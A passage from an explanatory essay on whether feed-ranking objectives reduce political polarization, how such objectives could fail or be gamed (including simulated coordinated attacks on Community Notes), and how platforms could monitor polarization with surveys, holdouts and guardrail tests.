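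Other researchers have simulated users to avoid the expense of recruiting thousands of people. Törnberg and colleagues (2023) used language models as the users of an artificial social network to compare alternative feeds. Stray and colleagues count this among the studies suggesting that a different algorithm could reduce polarization. They are less convinced by laboratory studies in which real people use imitation platforms, because the results have been inconclusive and may not carry over to ordinary use. Simulated users call for at least as much caution. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that even minimal changes to how algorithms sort content can shift polarization within groups and how accurately the groups judge reality. Such results are useful for choosing which rankings to try, but the field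 experiments are a much better guide to the size of the effects.

### Is the effect worth having?

The researchers often express their results in years of polarization. At the rate the American thermometer gap has been growing, a fall of 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years, and Piccardi and colleagues equate their result with three. Expressing the change in years makes it sound large, but the gap averaged about 40 degrees in the larger experiment, and a fall of 1.5 degrees leaves 96% of it. The comparison also holds only if the change lasts as the historical one did, and neither experiment followed people after their feeds returned to normal.

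The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge narrowed the thermometer gap by about 0.04 standard deviations, a respectable result compared with other treatments, given that participants didn't have to do anything. In Levy's 2021 experiment, subscribing to news from the other political side narrowed the gap by 0.96 degrees, or about 0.03 standard deviations. People had to be persuaded to subscribe in that experiment, whereas a ranking reaches everyone who opens the app.

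The meta-analysis *Why depolarization is hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) found a much larger average effect of 5.4 degrees. As Stray and colleagues point out, most of the treatments it covers were single encounters, and the meta-analysis raised serious doubts about whether their effects last or could reach large numbers of people. Like these treatments, the mock feed lasted a few minutes, and its effect of about five degrees was measured almost immediately.

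Stray and colleagues argue that a ranking doesn't need to have a lasting effect if the platform never switches it off. They add that users generally adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so their experiment probably captured its long-run effect. The January survey suggests that the altered feeds were still having an effect after a few months. But the main estimate averages the November and January surveys, so it can't show whether the effect was growing, stable or fading.

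### Would changing a whole platform do more?

Stray and colleagues expect that a broader change would have a larger effect. The most straightforward reason is that the experiment did not change feeds on phones. If participants did half of their scrolling on a desktop and the effect were proportional to exposure, changing their phone feeds too would double it, to about 3 degrees. The X experiment gives some reason to doubt that effects are proportional, but it would be surprising if changing phone feeds made no difference.

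They also argue that users who become less polarized will like and share polarizing content less often, so their friends will see less of it. Kalra's experiment in India suggests that this effect may be weak, because users' sharing of toxic posts fell by a smaller percentage than their exposure to them.

The largest gain could come if politicians, publishers and others who post for a living changed their style, but they had no reason to do so for a few thousand volunteers. If Facebook ranked everyone's posts this way, they would probably notice, as BuzzFeed did in 2018. Some would become more constructive, while others would learn which words the classifier penalises and express the same contempt without them.

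There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Both browser experiments studied volunteers, and Piccardi and colleagues excluded people who saw little politics, since an altered ranking could hardly affect them. An average across all of a platform's users would include those people. A whole-platform change might well have two or three times the effect the experiments found, but so far nobody has measured this, and nobody has evidence that such a change would close most of a 40-degree gap.

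### None of these rankings was trained on the surveys

In all of the academic experiments, people decided what the ranking should favour and used surveys only to check the result. Diverse Approval adjusted its sources and filters along the way, but no software changed a ranking to improve anyone's thermometer rating. The experiments therefore support using content measures to promote or demote posts, but they provide no evidence about a recommender trained to change attitudes.

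These tests also put very little optimisation pressure on the measures. Each ranking could use only the few dozen posts a platform had just supplied, plus whatever the researchers added, and the people writing those posts didn't know that a classifier would score them. Even so, one measure failed. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward nuance, but dropped their nuance classifier after finding that it mostly responded to the length of comments. Software that adjusted the feed to raise that score would have learned to fill the feed with long comments.

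## How could a polarization objective do harm?

A platform that ranked everyone's posts by a polarization measure for years would optimise that measure much harder than the field experiments did. The score could then improve while people became no better off, or worse off. Nobody has published a trial of that kind, so the evidence on how such an objective might fail comes from details of the smaller experiments and from simulated attacks on Community Notes. Several of the possible failures are supported only by argument.

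### Politics could disappear from the feed

The easiest way to reduce hostility between parties is to show people less politics. Suppose 20 of every 100 posts in a feed are political, with an average hostility score of 0.4, and the rest score zero. The feed's average is 0.08. If the software replaces half of the political posts with cat videos, the average falls to 0.04, although the remaining political posts are as hostile as before. A platform can detect this by reporting the number of political posts and their average hostility separately.

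It isn't yet clear whether this happened in the largest field experiment, because Stray and colleagues are saving their counts of political posts for a companion study. One of their rankings, Diverse Approval, added posts about political or social issues whenever they made up less than 15% of a batch.

A minimum share of political content is the obvious safeguard, but someone has to define what counts as political. From mid-November, the same ranking left city and state politics out of the posts it inserted, which was sensible in a study of people across the United States. On a real platform, though, a feed could meet its 15% minimum with national stories and show residents nothing about their own city council. Many users would like less politics, and a platform can offer them that as a setting without counting the result as a reduction in hostility.

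### Complaints of injustice could lose their audience

People who are angry about an injustice use many of the same words as people who despise their opponents. The ranking that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones used separate classifiers for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation, but Stray and colleagues averaged the scores because they were so strongly correlated. The same posts may tend to show all three qualities, or the classifiers may be unable to distinguish them. Either way, the ranking would demote a post expressing outrage at a wrongful eviction much as it would demote one that dehumanises opponents. The team also dropped classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language because they flagged too many constructive posts.

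The Challenging Stereotypes ranking was stricter about the posts it added. A language model judged whether each candidate "provokes outrage, resentment, or strong negative emotion", and the software excluded posts that scored too high, along with very pessimistic ones. An accurate report of police brutality could fail such a test because it provokes justified outrage. The filter only chose which posts to insert, so it didn't demote anyone's complaint, but a platform that put the same test into its objective would demote such complaints.

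Minorities could lose more than others. Groups that suffer more injustice have more of it to report. Dialect is a second route: if the people who label the training data mistake friendly banter in an unfamiliar dialect for insults, the classifier will learn their mistake. Stray and colleagues break down survey answers by race, which helps to show how different readers responded but not whose posts lost visibility. For that, a platform would have to compare the rate

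$$P(\text{demoted} \mid \text{civil}, g)$$

across groups of authors *g*, with members of each group helping to judge which posts are civil. If the software demotes 4% of one group's civil posts and 8% of another's, the second group is paying twice as much for the classifier's errors.

A stricter definition of hostility would also help. A tenant's angry post about the council would rarely express four of the eight antidemocratic attitudes, the threshold that Piccardi and colleagues used. But a calm call for violence might express only two or three, so the stricter definition would miss it.

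Sarkar and Hadfield point out that legislators and courts look to social media to gauge public opinion. If demotion discourages people from complaining at all, these officials might think the public is more contented than it is, though nobody has tested this.

### People could cool towards their own side

A system trained on the thermometer gap would reduce it in whichever way was easier. Suppose someone rates her own party at 75 degrees and the other at 20. Posts about reasonable opponents might raise her rating of the other party to 30, which would reduce the gap to 45. A stream of posts about scandals in her own party might lower her rating of it to 60, which would reduce the gap to 40, so the system would show her the scandal posts.

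Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge seem to have come to feel less warmly towards their own party, although none of the software was designed to cause this. Some cooling may be healthy, since less loyal voters may be more willing to punish their own leaders for breaking democratic rules. But people who become disgusted with both parties may stop voting, and a measure of the gap between their feelings towards the two parties would still improve.

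This is the easiest failure to prevent. The objective can reward only warmth towards the other party, and the platform can limit how far people's ratings of their own party fall. This would still leave out people who support neither party.

### Both sides can approve of the wrong posts

If a measure counts only the lower of the two parties' approval rates, a soup recipe liked by 15% of left-leaning viewers and 14% of right-leaning ones scores 0.14. It ranks above a proposed compromise on housing that is liked by 12% and 10% and scores 0.10. *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025) warns of a similar bias in notes, where bridging algorithms favour topics on which people can agree and may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false.

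A platform could score each post relative to the average for its topic. If recipes average 0.14 and posts about housing average 0.04, a recipe that scores 0.14 would get an adjusted score of zero, and a housing compromise that scores 0.10 would get 0.06. This removes the advantage recipes get from their topic, but a post saying that everyone deserves a decent home might still outscore one that says where to build homes. Staff could check for this by reading the hundred highest-scoring political posts and counting how many contain a claim that anyone disputes.

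Agreement between parties can also rest on a shared prejudice. Suppose a tenth of each party belongs to a religious minority, and a post mocking that minority appeals to none of its members but to 40% of everyone else. Approval is 36% in both parties, so the post scores 0.36, far above the housing compromise. The post would score zero if the measure compared the minority with everyone else instead of one party with the other.

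Community Notes is limited by placing every rater and note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, observe that biases also follow race, gender, age and social class. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, warn that if more scales were added, the algorithm might start to bridge differences in writing style or sense of humour, which have little to do with the conflict.

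If a platform names the groups itself and requires approval from all of them, each extra group gives bland posts a greater advantage. A pointed post with an independent 70% chance of satisfying each group would satisfy two groups 49% of the time, but six groups only 12% of the time. It may be better to rank posts by party approval and let smaller groups block posts that attack them, though they could also block criticism.

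### Groups could fake agreement or prevent it

If creators switched to insults that the classifier misses, hostility scores would fall, but members of the insulted group who rated a random sample of posts would find them as hostile as before. No platform is known to have ranked its feed this way long enough to show how often this would happen.

The evidence on coordinated voting is better because X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes. Selvam and colleagues used them to simulate an attack offline. Because the algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, an attacker needs accounts whose ratings make them appear to disagree with one another.

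The attacker first trains a small model to predict from a note's text how the algorithm will score it and which side it will appeal to. Each of the attacker's accounts then rates existing notes as someone with its assigned viewpoint would. In the simulation, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up with viewpoints spread between about −0.4 and 0.4. Finally, the accounts all rate the same note as helpful, and the algorithm counts their votes as agreement between the two sides.

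Selvam and colleagues calculated how many recent notes such accounts could push over the publication threshold of 0.40 with fewer than ten votes.

| Notes scoring below | Attackers' viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Attackers' viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.24 (the median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |

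The paper's headline figure of 10.7% assumes a wider range of viewpoints than the simulated accounts achieved. With the range they did achieve, the figure is 7.0%. The worst notes were safe in both cases. Manipulating one note would cost an estimated $30.50, nearly all of it for ten phone numbers at $3 a month.

The analysis also found that a "not helpful" vote can sometimes raise a note's score. With the raters' own numbers held fixed, the algorithm in effect fits a line through the ratings, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis, and scores the note by the line's height at viewpoint zero. Suppose three raters with viewpoints of −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6 all rate a note 1, so the line is flat at a height of 1. If a rater at −1 then rates the note 0, the best-fitting line slopes upwards to the right, and its height at zero rises to about 1.9. In the real algorithm, penalties on large numbers shrink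 this effect, and such a vote would rarely be an attacker's best choice.

These calculations leave out X's other defences. One looks for accounts that keep voting together, so it should work better the more an attacker reuses the same accounts. Another requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, which hardly hinders attackers with accounts on both sides.

X has since added a stronger check. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings it solicited from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose who is asked. If X asked 1% of contributors, an attacker would need about 1,000 accounts, costing about $3,000 in total, to get ten votes. That estimate comes from a simple cost model, not a test of the complete system. An outside test would be valuable, since four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI. A feed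 would be harder to protect because no platform could solicit ratings for every post, but it could solicit them for the few that are about to reach a large audience.

Truong and colleagues simulated attackers who try to suppress notes, using 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters voted against every helpful note that favoured one side, the algorithm published almost none of those notes, while the other side's helpful notes were unaffected. As few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes when honest raters were also polarized or chose which notes to rate based on the notes' slant. A large enough group of attackers also escapes the rule that drops raters who often disagree with the algorithm's verdicts, because the group's votes change those verdicts.

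X's data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, so 5% of them would be nearly 58,000 people, which would be difficult to organise. A smaller group might succeed by concentrating on a few notes. The share of targeted notes that were published fell from around 20% to around 1%, and the platform could notice such a drop if it had a reliable way to tell which side each note favours. However, the algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during an attack.

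Neither simulation shows that anyone has carried out these attacks successfully. But Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating, so the motive exists. Attackers would gain more from manipulating an objective that changed the visibility of millions of posts than from manipulating a note.

### Hostility could fall without making violence less likely

Newer evidence supports the finding by Voelkel's team that animosity can fall without a matching fall in support for violence or undemocratic practices. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes AI conversations in which participants met disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other side. Neither kind meaningfully changed participants' willingness to justify violence or undemocratic actions by their party, but few supported such things to begin with, so there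 was little room for improvement.

Stray and colleagues estimated that support for partisan violence rose by 0.020 standard deviations, although a change that small could easily be due to chance. Earlier researchers found that one intervention reduced partisan animosity but increased support for partisan violence, so a platform that tracked only animosity would have considered it a success.

Separate survey questions about violence and democratic rules can reveal this failure, but they are little help in assessing the risk from the few people who might attack someone. Reports of threats and the judgment of people who know the local conflict are probably better guides to that risk than any average.

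### Would a calmer feed favour the people in power?

The political objection is that reducing polarization may be the wrong goal, even if the measure works. People who are satisfied with how things are have little reason to be angry, so a penalty on anger falls mainly on those who want change. For example, tenants may get attention only by making a fuss, while a landlord can defend the existing rules politely.

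In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) makes a broader case against bridging-based ranking. He agrees that existing feeds do not support democratic values, but doubts that any single metric could. He argues that a system that optimises too hard for agreement will soften or remove opposing views. For example, people who warn about climate change might have to make the news sound less alarming so that more readers will accept it. Clyde thinks that extreme positions are sometimes necessary to move a society forward, and that rights to speak and associate can't be traded against a score.

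Clyde also denies that a score can replace deliberation. He compares ranking by such a score with mini-publics, in which a varied group of citizens spends a few days discussing an issue with moderators and experts. These meetings often reduce polarization and change people's minds. Clyde considers them democratic because participants leave with opinions they have thought through and can endorse. Someone whose feed has been reordered has not taken part in any such deliberation, and may not know why some posts appeared and others didn't.

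Defenders of a polarization objective can answer much of this from the traditions that Stray draws on. Conflict transformation would change how the tenants and the landlord fight without requiring the tenants to drop their grievance. Agonistic democracy, Mouffe's ideal of politics between adversaries, requires voters to have real alternatives, so a feed that made every party sound the same would fail that requirement. On this account, the objective should penalise posts that deny opponents their humanity or their right to take part, but not posts that express anger or make radical demands.

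Designers need not claim that a ranking formula replaces deliberation. Some formula has to order the feed anyway, and one that ranks posts higher for drawing angry replies isn't deliberative either. A less hostile feed might make it easier for people to argue productively elsewhere.

This reply defends the aim better than it defends the measure. The software has to distinguish fierce opposition from dehumanisation in millions of posts, and the correlation between scores for moral outrage and alienation suggests that it may not. Conflict transformation also aims to resolve the underlying injustice, but the objective doesn't measure whether that happens. The score would improve by the same amount whether hostility fell because the council repaired the damp flats or because the tenants gave up.

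The demand for mutual recognition is also harder on some people than on others. If one party wants to take the vote away from a minority, members of that minority have good reason not to treat that party as a legitimate opponent. An objective that equally penalised their hostility and the hostility directed at them would treat two very different positions alike. Defenders of the objective could make exceptions, but then the company would be judging who is in the right, which Stray and his co-authors wanted to avoid.

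Agonistic democracy relies on institutions in which people who lose can organise and try again, but users can't vote out a ranking formula. A platform could publish the measure, let outsiders examine it and ask a mini-public to choose what it should penalise. This would give the objective a better claim to legitimacy, but the mini-public's members would still be deciding for many more people who had never discussed it.

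### What would each safeguard leave unprotected?

No safeguard covers all these failures, and some make others worse.

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| A low weight | Limits the damage from any one error | Groups that the measure misjudges every time |
| Several measures | Exposes cooling towards one's own side, or a rise in support for violence | Anything that all the measures miss |
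| Limits instead of maximisation | Removes the reward for ever lower scores | Wrongly scored posts once the feed reaches the limit |
| Regular revision | Makes tricks go out of date | Users harmed before the next revision |
| Human review of demoted posts | Finds complaints mistaken for hostility | Posts that discouraged people never write |
| User choice | Gives people some control over their own feeds | People attacked in other users' feeds |

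Giving the polarization measure a low weight is the simplest precaution, but small errors can still add up. If a classifier always misclassifies one community's dialect as polarizing, people in that community may lose 5% of their audience on every post for years, and no single demotion would be large enough to attract attention.

Using several measures works best if the platform sets a limit for each one instead of averaging them. Suppose a new ranking narrows the thermometer gap by 0.10 standard deviations but raises support for violence by 0.05. The average of the two improves by 0.025, so a platform optimising the average would adopt the ranking. A platform that allowed no rise in support for violence would reject it, provided that its survey was large enough to detect the rise. The measures should also come from different kinds of evidence, since three classifiers trained on the same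 comments will probably make the same mistakes.

Revising the measure forces creators to find new ways to game it, but it also makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare. A platform can run both versions together for a few months to see how much of any improvement comes from the change of version. Keeping the details secret would also make gaming harder, but the openness that made the simulated attack on Community Notes so easy also allowed researchers to find the weakness and help fix it.

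If posts by a small community make up 1% of demotions, a reviewer who reads a random sample of 300 demoted posts will see about three from that community, too few to reveal a pattern. The platform should sample posts by such groups separately and include reviewers who understand how their members write. It should also let authors appeal, which requires telling them that it has demoted their posts.

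Letting users choose their feed partly addresses the democratic objection, because people can refuse a feed they consider manipulative. But the most hostile users may be the first to refuse it. Someone they threaten can choose the gentlest feed available and never see the threats, while people who might act on those threats still see them.

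## How could continuous monitoring guide platform design?

A platform can avoid many of the failures of a polarization objective by keeping the measure out of the ranking formula and giving it to the people who design the feed. They would see whether users were becoming more hostile and which product changes had contributed, then decide how to respond. This is slower than automatic ranking and requires a large number of survey responses.

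Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms. They describe four ways a company can use a metric: as a goal for the whole company or a team, as a team's goal for six to twelve months, as a test of whether to launch a feature after a week or two, and as a term in the ranking formula. Only the last matches Stray's strongest proposal for a polarization objective, and monitoring would inform the other three uses.

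### The parts of a monitoring system

In a basic rolling survey, the platform invites a new random sample of users each day to rate their own side and the other side on a feeling thermometer. It sends the invitations at random times because people who have just read a political feed answer differently. Analysts can see whether the gap between the two ratings drifts slowly or jumps suddenly, but they can't tell why. An election, for example, could widen the gap without any change to the feed.

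To find out what causes changes in the survey results, the platform records which product experiments each respondent was in. Platforms can run many experiments at once and assign users to each one independently, so a single answer can provide data for dozens of them. But small experiments include few respondents. If 1,000 users answer the survey every day, a two-week experiment on 1% of users will include only about 140 of them, so the platform has to invite extra users to take the survey when it tests an important change.

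Some effects take longer than two weeks, so a platform also needs a long-term holdout, a random group of users kept on an older version of the product for months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which Facebook removed, for some users, some of the ranking terms that demoted low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month those users were more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered within three months. Both results concern platform use, but there is little reason to expect users' feelings about opponents to settle any faster.

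Surveys and holdouts are too slow for a crisis, so for early warning staff can run a hostility classifier on a random daily sample of the posts that users saw. If 1% of posts are normally hostile, a sample of 5,000 will contain about 50 hostile posts on average, and between 36 and 64 on most days. A rise to 100 would be obvious on the first day. People should then read the flagged posts to check whether they are hostile or only report distressing news.

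The company also needs to decide in advance what it will do about a bad reading, because people who have spent months on a feature can usually find a reason to ignore one. The thresholds in this table are invented, but they show the kind of commitment a company could make.

| Bad reading | Action fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| The hostile share of sampled posts doubles for two days | Staff read the posts and check recent ranking changes |
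| The thermometer gap widens by 2 degrees in three months | Analysts compare the holdout and an outside survey |
| A launch test cannot rule out a rise of 0.5 degrees | The launch waits |
| The gap is 1 degree wider among current users than in the holdout | The company retests the year's largest changes and reverses those that fail |

### How many people have to answer?

In the largest field experiment, by Stray and colleagues, alternative rankings narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees. Suppose a platform wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size at the 5% significance level, and people's gaps have a standard deviation of 30 degrees. The number of people it needs in each group is

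$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 30^2}{1.5^2} \approx 6{,}270$$

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the change to be detected. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Surveying the same people before and after the change requires far fewer people, because someone's first answer predicts most of the second. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, the platform needs 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 times as many people, or about 2,260 per group. If people's gaps varied more, with a standard deviation of 35 degrees, it would need about 8,500 per group without the earlier survey and 3,100 with it.

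An effect of 1.5 degrees is also large for a ranking change. It is 0.05 standard deviations in this example, and Cunningham and colleagues report that effects on broad outcomes such as polarization and well-being are typically smaller than that after one to six months. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times the sample. Facebook had a similar problem when it asked users whether they were satisfied with its products or thought the company cared about them. An internal document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

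Testing every change separately is therefore impractical. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a set of policy proposals on recommender design, estimates that platforms may make dozens or hundreds of changes to their algorithms each year. Testing 200 changes separately, with 2,260 people per group, would require about 900,000 people to answer two surveys each, and would still miss most effects of the usual size. Even if none of the 200 changes had any effect, about ten would appear to have a significant one, and about five of those would appear to widen the gap.

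Small harms can also add up. If thirty changes each widen the gap by 0.05 degrees, together they widen it by 1.5. Detecting the effect of any one change would take about two million people per group, even with a baseline survey. But a holdout that received none of the thirty could reveal their combined effect with 2,260 people per group. The platform would then know to investigate, though not which changes were responsible.

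An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a new feed widens the gap by 5 degrees among the tenth of users who read the most politics and has no effect on anyone else. The average gap widens by 0.5 degrees, and detecting that without a baseline survey would take about 56,400 people per group. Surveying only the affected tenth would take about 560 per group. The Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends that holdouts include extra people from groups at particular risk and from among the heaviest users.

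The problem is harder in small countries because there may not be enough people to ask. If a country has 200,000 users and 2% of those invited answer both surveys, a platform that invited everyone could form two groups of only 2,000 and detect nothing smaller than about 1.6 degrees. Response rates this low are not unusual. In a survey in early 2025, Pew Research Center got answers from 89% of the panel members it sampled, but the response rate was 3% after counting people who had refused to join the panel or had left it.

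A platform could pool data from several small countries, but their conflicts may differ. It could also pool data over several years, but the answer might come too late. It would have to rely more on samples of posts and on the judgment of people who know the local conflict. It could wait to test risky changes in small countries until it had evidence from larger ones, though a feed that is safe in one conflict may be harmful in another.

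### What should happen to a doubtful launch?

A platform can use a guardrail metric to decide whether to block or reverse a product change, but does not try to maximise it. Suppose a new way of recommending videos increases time spent by 0.5%. The thermometer gap is 0.4 degrees wider among people with the new version, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 1.0. Even with a baseline survey, an interval that narrow requires about 6,900 people per group.

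If the company blocked only changes that significantly widened the gap, it would approve this one, because the interval includes zero. That rule gives product teams a reason to survey as few people as possible, since small samples produce wide intervals and almost nothing counts as significant. It would be better to require evidence that a change is safe. The company could set a limit beforehand, such as a rise of 0.5 degrees, and launch only if the whole interval is below it. The interval here reaches 1.0, so the company would delay the launch. The extra time users spend on the platform wouldn't change that decision, because the rule doesn't let engagement compensate for hostility.

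The rule might then allow the team to double its sample once. That would shrink the margin of error from 0.6 to about 0.42 degrees, so the feature would pass only if the estimate fell below about 0.08. If the estimate stayed at 0.4, the company would drop or redesign the feature, although nobody had shown it was harmful. The rule has to fix the number of attempts in advance, because a team that could keep adding people and rechecking would have more chances to pass by luck.

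This rule would block many good features. With the original sample, a completely harmless change has only a 37% chance of passing the first test. Raising that to 80% would take about 20,300 people per group, or roughly 40,000 altogether. The company could instead raise the limit to 1 degree, which would let about 90% of harmless changes pass. But ten launches that each widened the gap by 0.9 degrees would then add 9 degrees, so the company would also need a limit on the year's combined effect, checked against the holdout. Requiring a test makes sense only for the few launches that could plausibly affect hostility, such as a new weight on replies, and not for changes such as a button's colour.

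### Effects that spread between users

A test on individual users misses harm that reaches both groups, such as hostile posts that people with the new feed write and their friends then read. Suppose a new ranking widens a user's gap by 0.3 degrees directly and, once everyone has it, by another 1.2 degrees through what other people post. In a test on 1% of users, both groups receive about a hundredth of the indirect effect, so it cancels out and the company measures 0.3 degrees. After the launch, the gap widens by 1.5 degrees. The change would have passed a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 degrees if the test had been precise enough.

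Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on the people who produce posts or on other users. Holdouts have the same limitation, because a user kept on last year's ranking still reads posts by politicians who have adapted to the current one.

A platform can capture more of the effect by changing the feed for everyone in some regions and nobody in others. In the same example, suppose residents of two regions get 80% of their posts from their own region and 20% from the other. The region with the new ranking gets the direct effect of 0.3 degrees and 80% of the indirect effect, or 1.26 degrees in total. The other gets 20% of the indirect effect, or 0.24 degrees. The difference is 1.02 degrees, about two-thirds of the true 1.5 and more than three times the effect measured in the individual test.

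Randomising by region requires many more people, because people in the same place resemble each other and share the same news. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of people surveyed in each region and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between regions. With 500 people per region and a ρ of just 0.01, the multiplier is about 6. The 6,270 people per group become about 37,600, spread over 75 regions with the new feed and 75 without it. Many countries can't be divided into 150 regions that have little contact with each other.

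Online communities may be easier to separate than regions. A platform could randomise clusters of users who mostly read each other, or whole discussion groups. Neither method would show how a national politician or newspaper responds, because their audiences span all the groups. To measure that, the platform would have to change the feed in a whole country and compare it with similar countries, ideally swapping the feeds later. With so few countries, a scandal or a close election could easily distort the result.

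### Staff can spoil the measure too

Goodhart's law still applies to a measure after it is removed from the ranking formula, because people can optimise for it too. Suppose a feature truly widens the gap by 0.5 degrees, exactly the limit. It has a 2.5% chance of passing the guardrail test by luck. If a team tests twenty equally harmful versions, each on different users, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The company would then have selected the version with the most misleading survey results, even though nobody cheated.

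If managers pay staff for improving the survey score, some will find easier ways to improve it than making users less hostile. They could schedule the quarterly survey for slow news days, exclude respondents who skip questions, or quietly show less political content beforehand. They could also exploit the wording of the questions. Workshop participants reported that asking users whether a post angered them often got significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a company can test wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

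Companies can also manipulate a holdout. Better Feeds points out that if engineers stop retraining the models that serve the holdout, its feed will deteriorate and the current version will look better. The Knight-Georgetown Institute therefore wants independent auditors to examine both versions every year. It also wants companies to publish the metrics they use to judge product teams and let auditors check them, because a company could otherwise publish one set and use another.

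A company should keep at least one measure out of all optimisation. This could be an outside survey, with different questions and respondents from the company's own, that the company never uses to train a model, choose between features or set anyone's pay. If the company's survey shows the gap narrowing but the outside one doesn't, something has probably gone wrong with the company's survey, and managers should investigate and repair it. If they instead chose whichever features did best on the outside survey, that survey would become a target too, and they would need another to check it.

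### The public measures so far

Platforms have run relevant surveys privately for years. Meta's "tracking reach of integrity problems survey" asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced bullying, misinformation, inflammatory posts and other problems in the past seven days. Such questions are more sensitive to product changes than questions about general attitudes. In 2020, for example, Instagram compared users with a holdout group and found that recent changes had reduced how severe people said bullying was, but not how many people reported it.

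The nearest public equivalent is the *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California's Neely Center. It follows a nationally representative sample of 1,965 Americans and asks whether, on each platform, they have had an experience that affected them negatively, seen content they considered bad for the world, learned something useful, or felt meaningfully connected to others. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reported that, up to January 2025, bad experiences held mostly steady while good ones increased on some platforms. The Integrity Institute's *How Do Polish Adults Use and Experience Social Media?* presented the index's first results from another country.

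The index is independent and uses the same questions for every platform, so no company can choose questions that flatter it. But it doesn't measure affective polarization, and it can't show whether a platform caused a bad experience or attracted people who were likely to have one. It is also imprecise for smaller platforms. If a quarter of the sample use a platform and 30% of them report a bad experience, the margin of error is about four percentage points, which is too large to detect the effects of most product changes.

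The peacebuilding organisation Build Up has tried to measure polarization itself. *The Kenya Polarization Footprint* (2025) describes its study of 5,000 Kenyans, which combined a survey with observations of their feeds on five platforms. The study scores each platform on the share of posts and comments that attack an identity group (attitude), the share of threads with such attacks in which nobody challenges them (norm), and how far users see separate sets of accounts (interaction). It then ranks the platforms on each score and adds up the ranks.

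| Platform | Attitude | Norm | Interaction | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.52% | 74.6% | 26.9 | 6 |
| Instagram | 0.36% | 77.7% | 31.6 | 7 |
| TikTok | 0.53% | 73.6% | 35.0 | 8 |
| YouTube | 0.62% | 66.0% | 48.9 | 9 |
| X | 3.83% | 83.0% | 62.5 | 15 |

X is clearly the worst on all three, but the order of the others means little. Their confidence intervals for attitude overlap heavily, and Facebook's attitude score is better than TikTok's by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If those two changed places, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok would tie for first. Adding ranks also hides that X's attitude score is more than six times the next highest, YouTube's.

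In the survey, Facebook users reported more hostility towards other parties, ethnicities and religions than users of most other platforms did, although Facebook's feeds ranked best. Build Up doesn't explain this. Facebook may attract people who are already more hostile, or the feed measures may miss something that makes them more hostile. Either way, the study can't support its claim that people who scroll through X are the most likely to become polarized, because it didn't compare the same people with and without X.

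Build Up (2025) proposes league tables to press platforms into reform, and raises the possibility of taxing them on their footprint. A tax would give companies a strong reason to lower the score with as little effort as possible. A platform could improve its norm score by promoting furious replies to hateful posts, since a furious reply may count as a challenge. It could improve its interaction score by showing everyone the same celebrities. The footprint is more useful as a warning that X needs closer investigation than as a basis for a tax.

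### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their design and algorithms, including effects on civic discourse, and submit to independent audits. The Act also gives researchers the right to access data. But it doesn't prescribe a measure of polarization, so a platform can assess its effect on civic discourse without asking users how they feel about each other. Banim (2025), in *Very Large Online Platforms*, proposes the polarization footprint to fill this gap, though according to *How Polarizing Is Your Feed?* nobody had yet deployed it in Europe.

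The Act's transparency rules leave out much of the information needed for monitoring. Platforms must publish the main parameters of their recommenders, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that their disclosures contained nothing about the metrics used to judge those systems or the teams that build them. In early 2025, the European Commission's inquiries into recommender systems were all pending. That December, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included failing to give researchers access to public data, but not for any effect of its feed on polarization.

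American law makes compulsory measurement harder. A 2024 Minnesota law requires platforms to disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. But a federal appeals court found that a California law forcing platforms to disclose their policies on hate speech and misinformation probably violated the First Amendment. Better Feeds therefore proposes compulsory publication of harm measurements for other countries. For the United States, it proposes that platforms continuously run holdouts of at least twelve months, start a new one each year, and publish the results. The results would include a measure of broader harms or benefits, such as well-being or conflict, but each platform would define its own measure.

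### Who should choose the questions?

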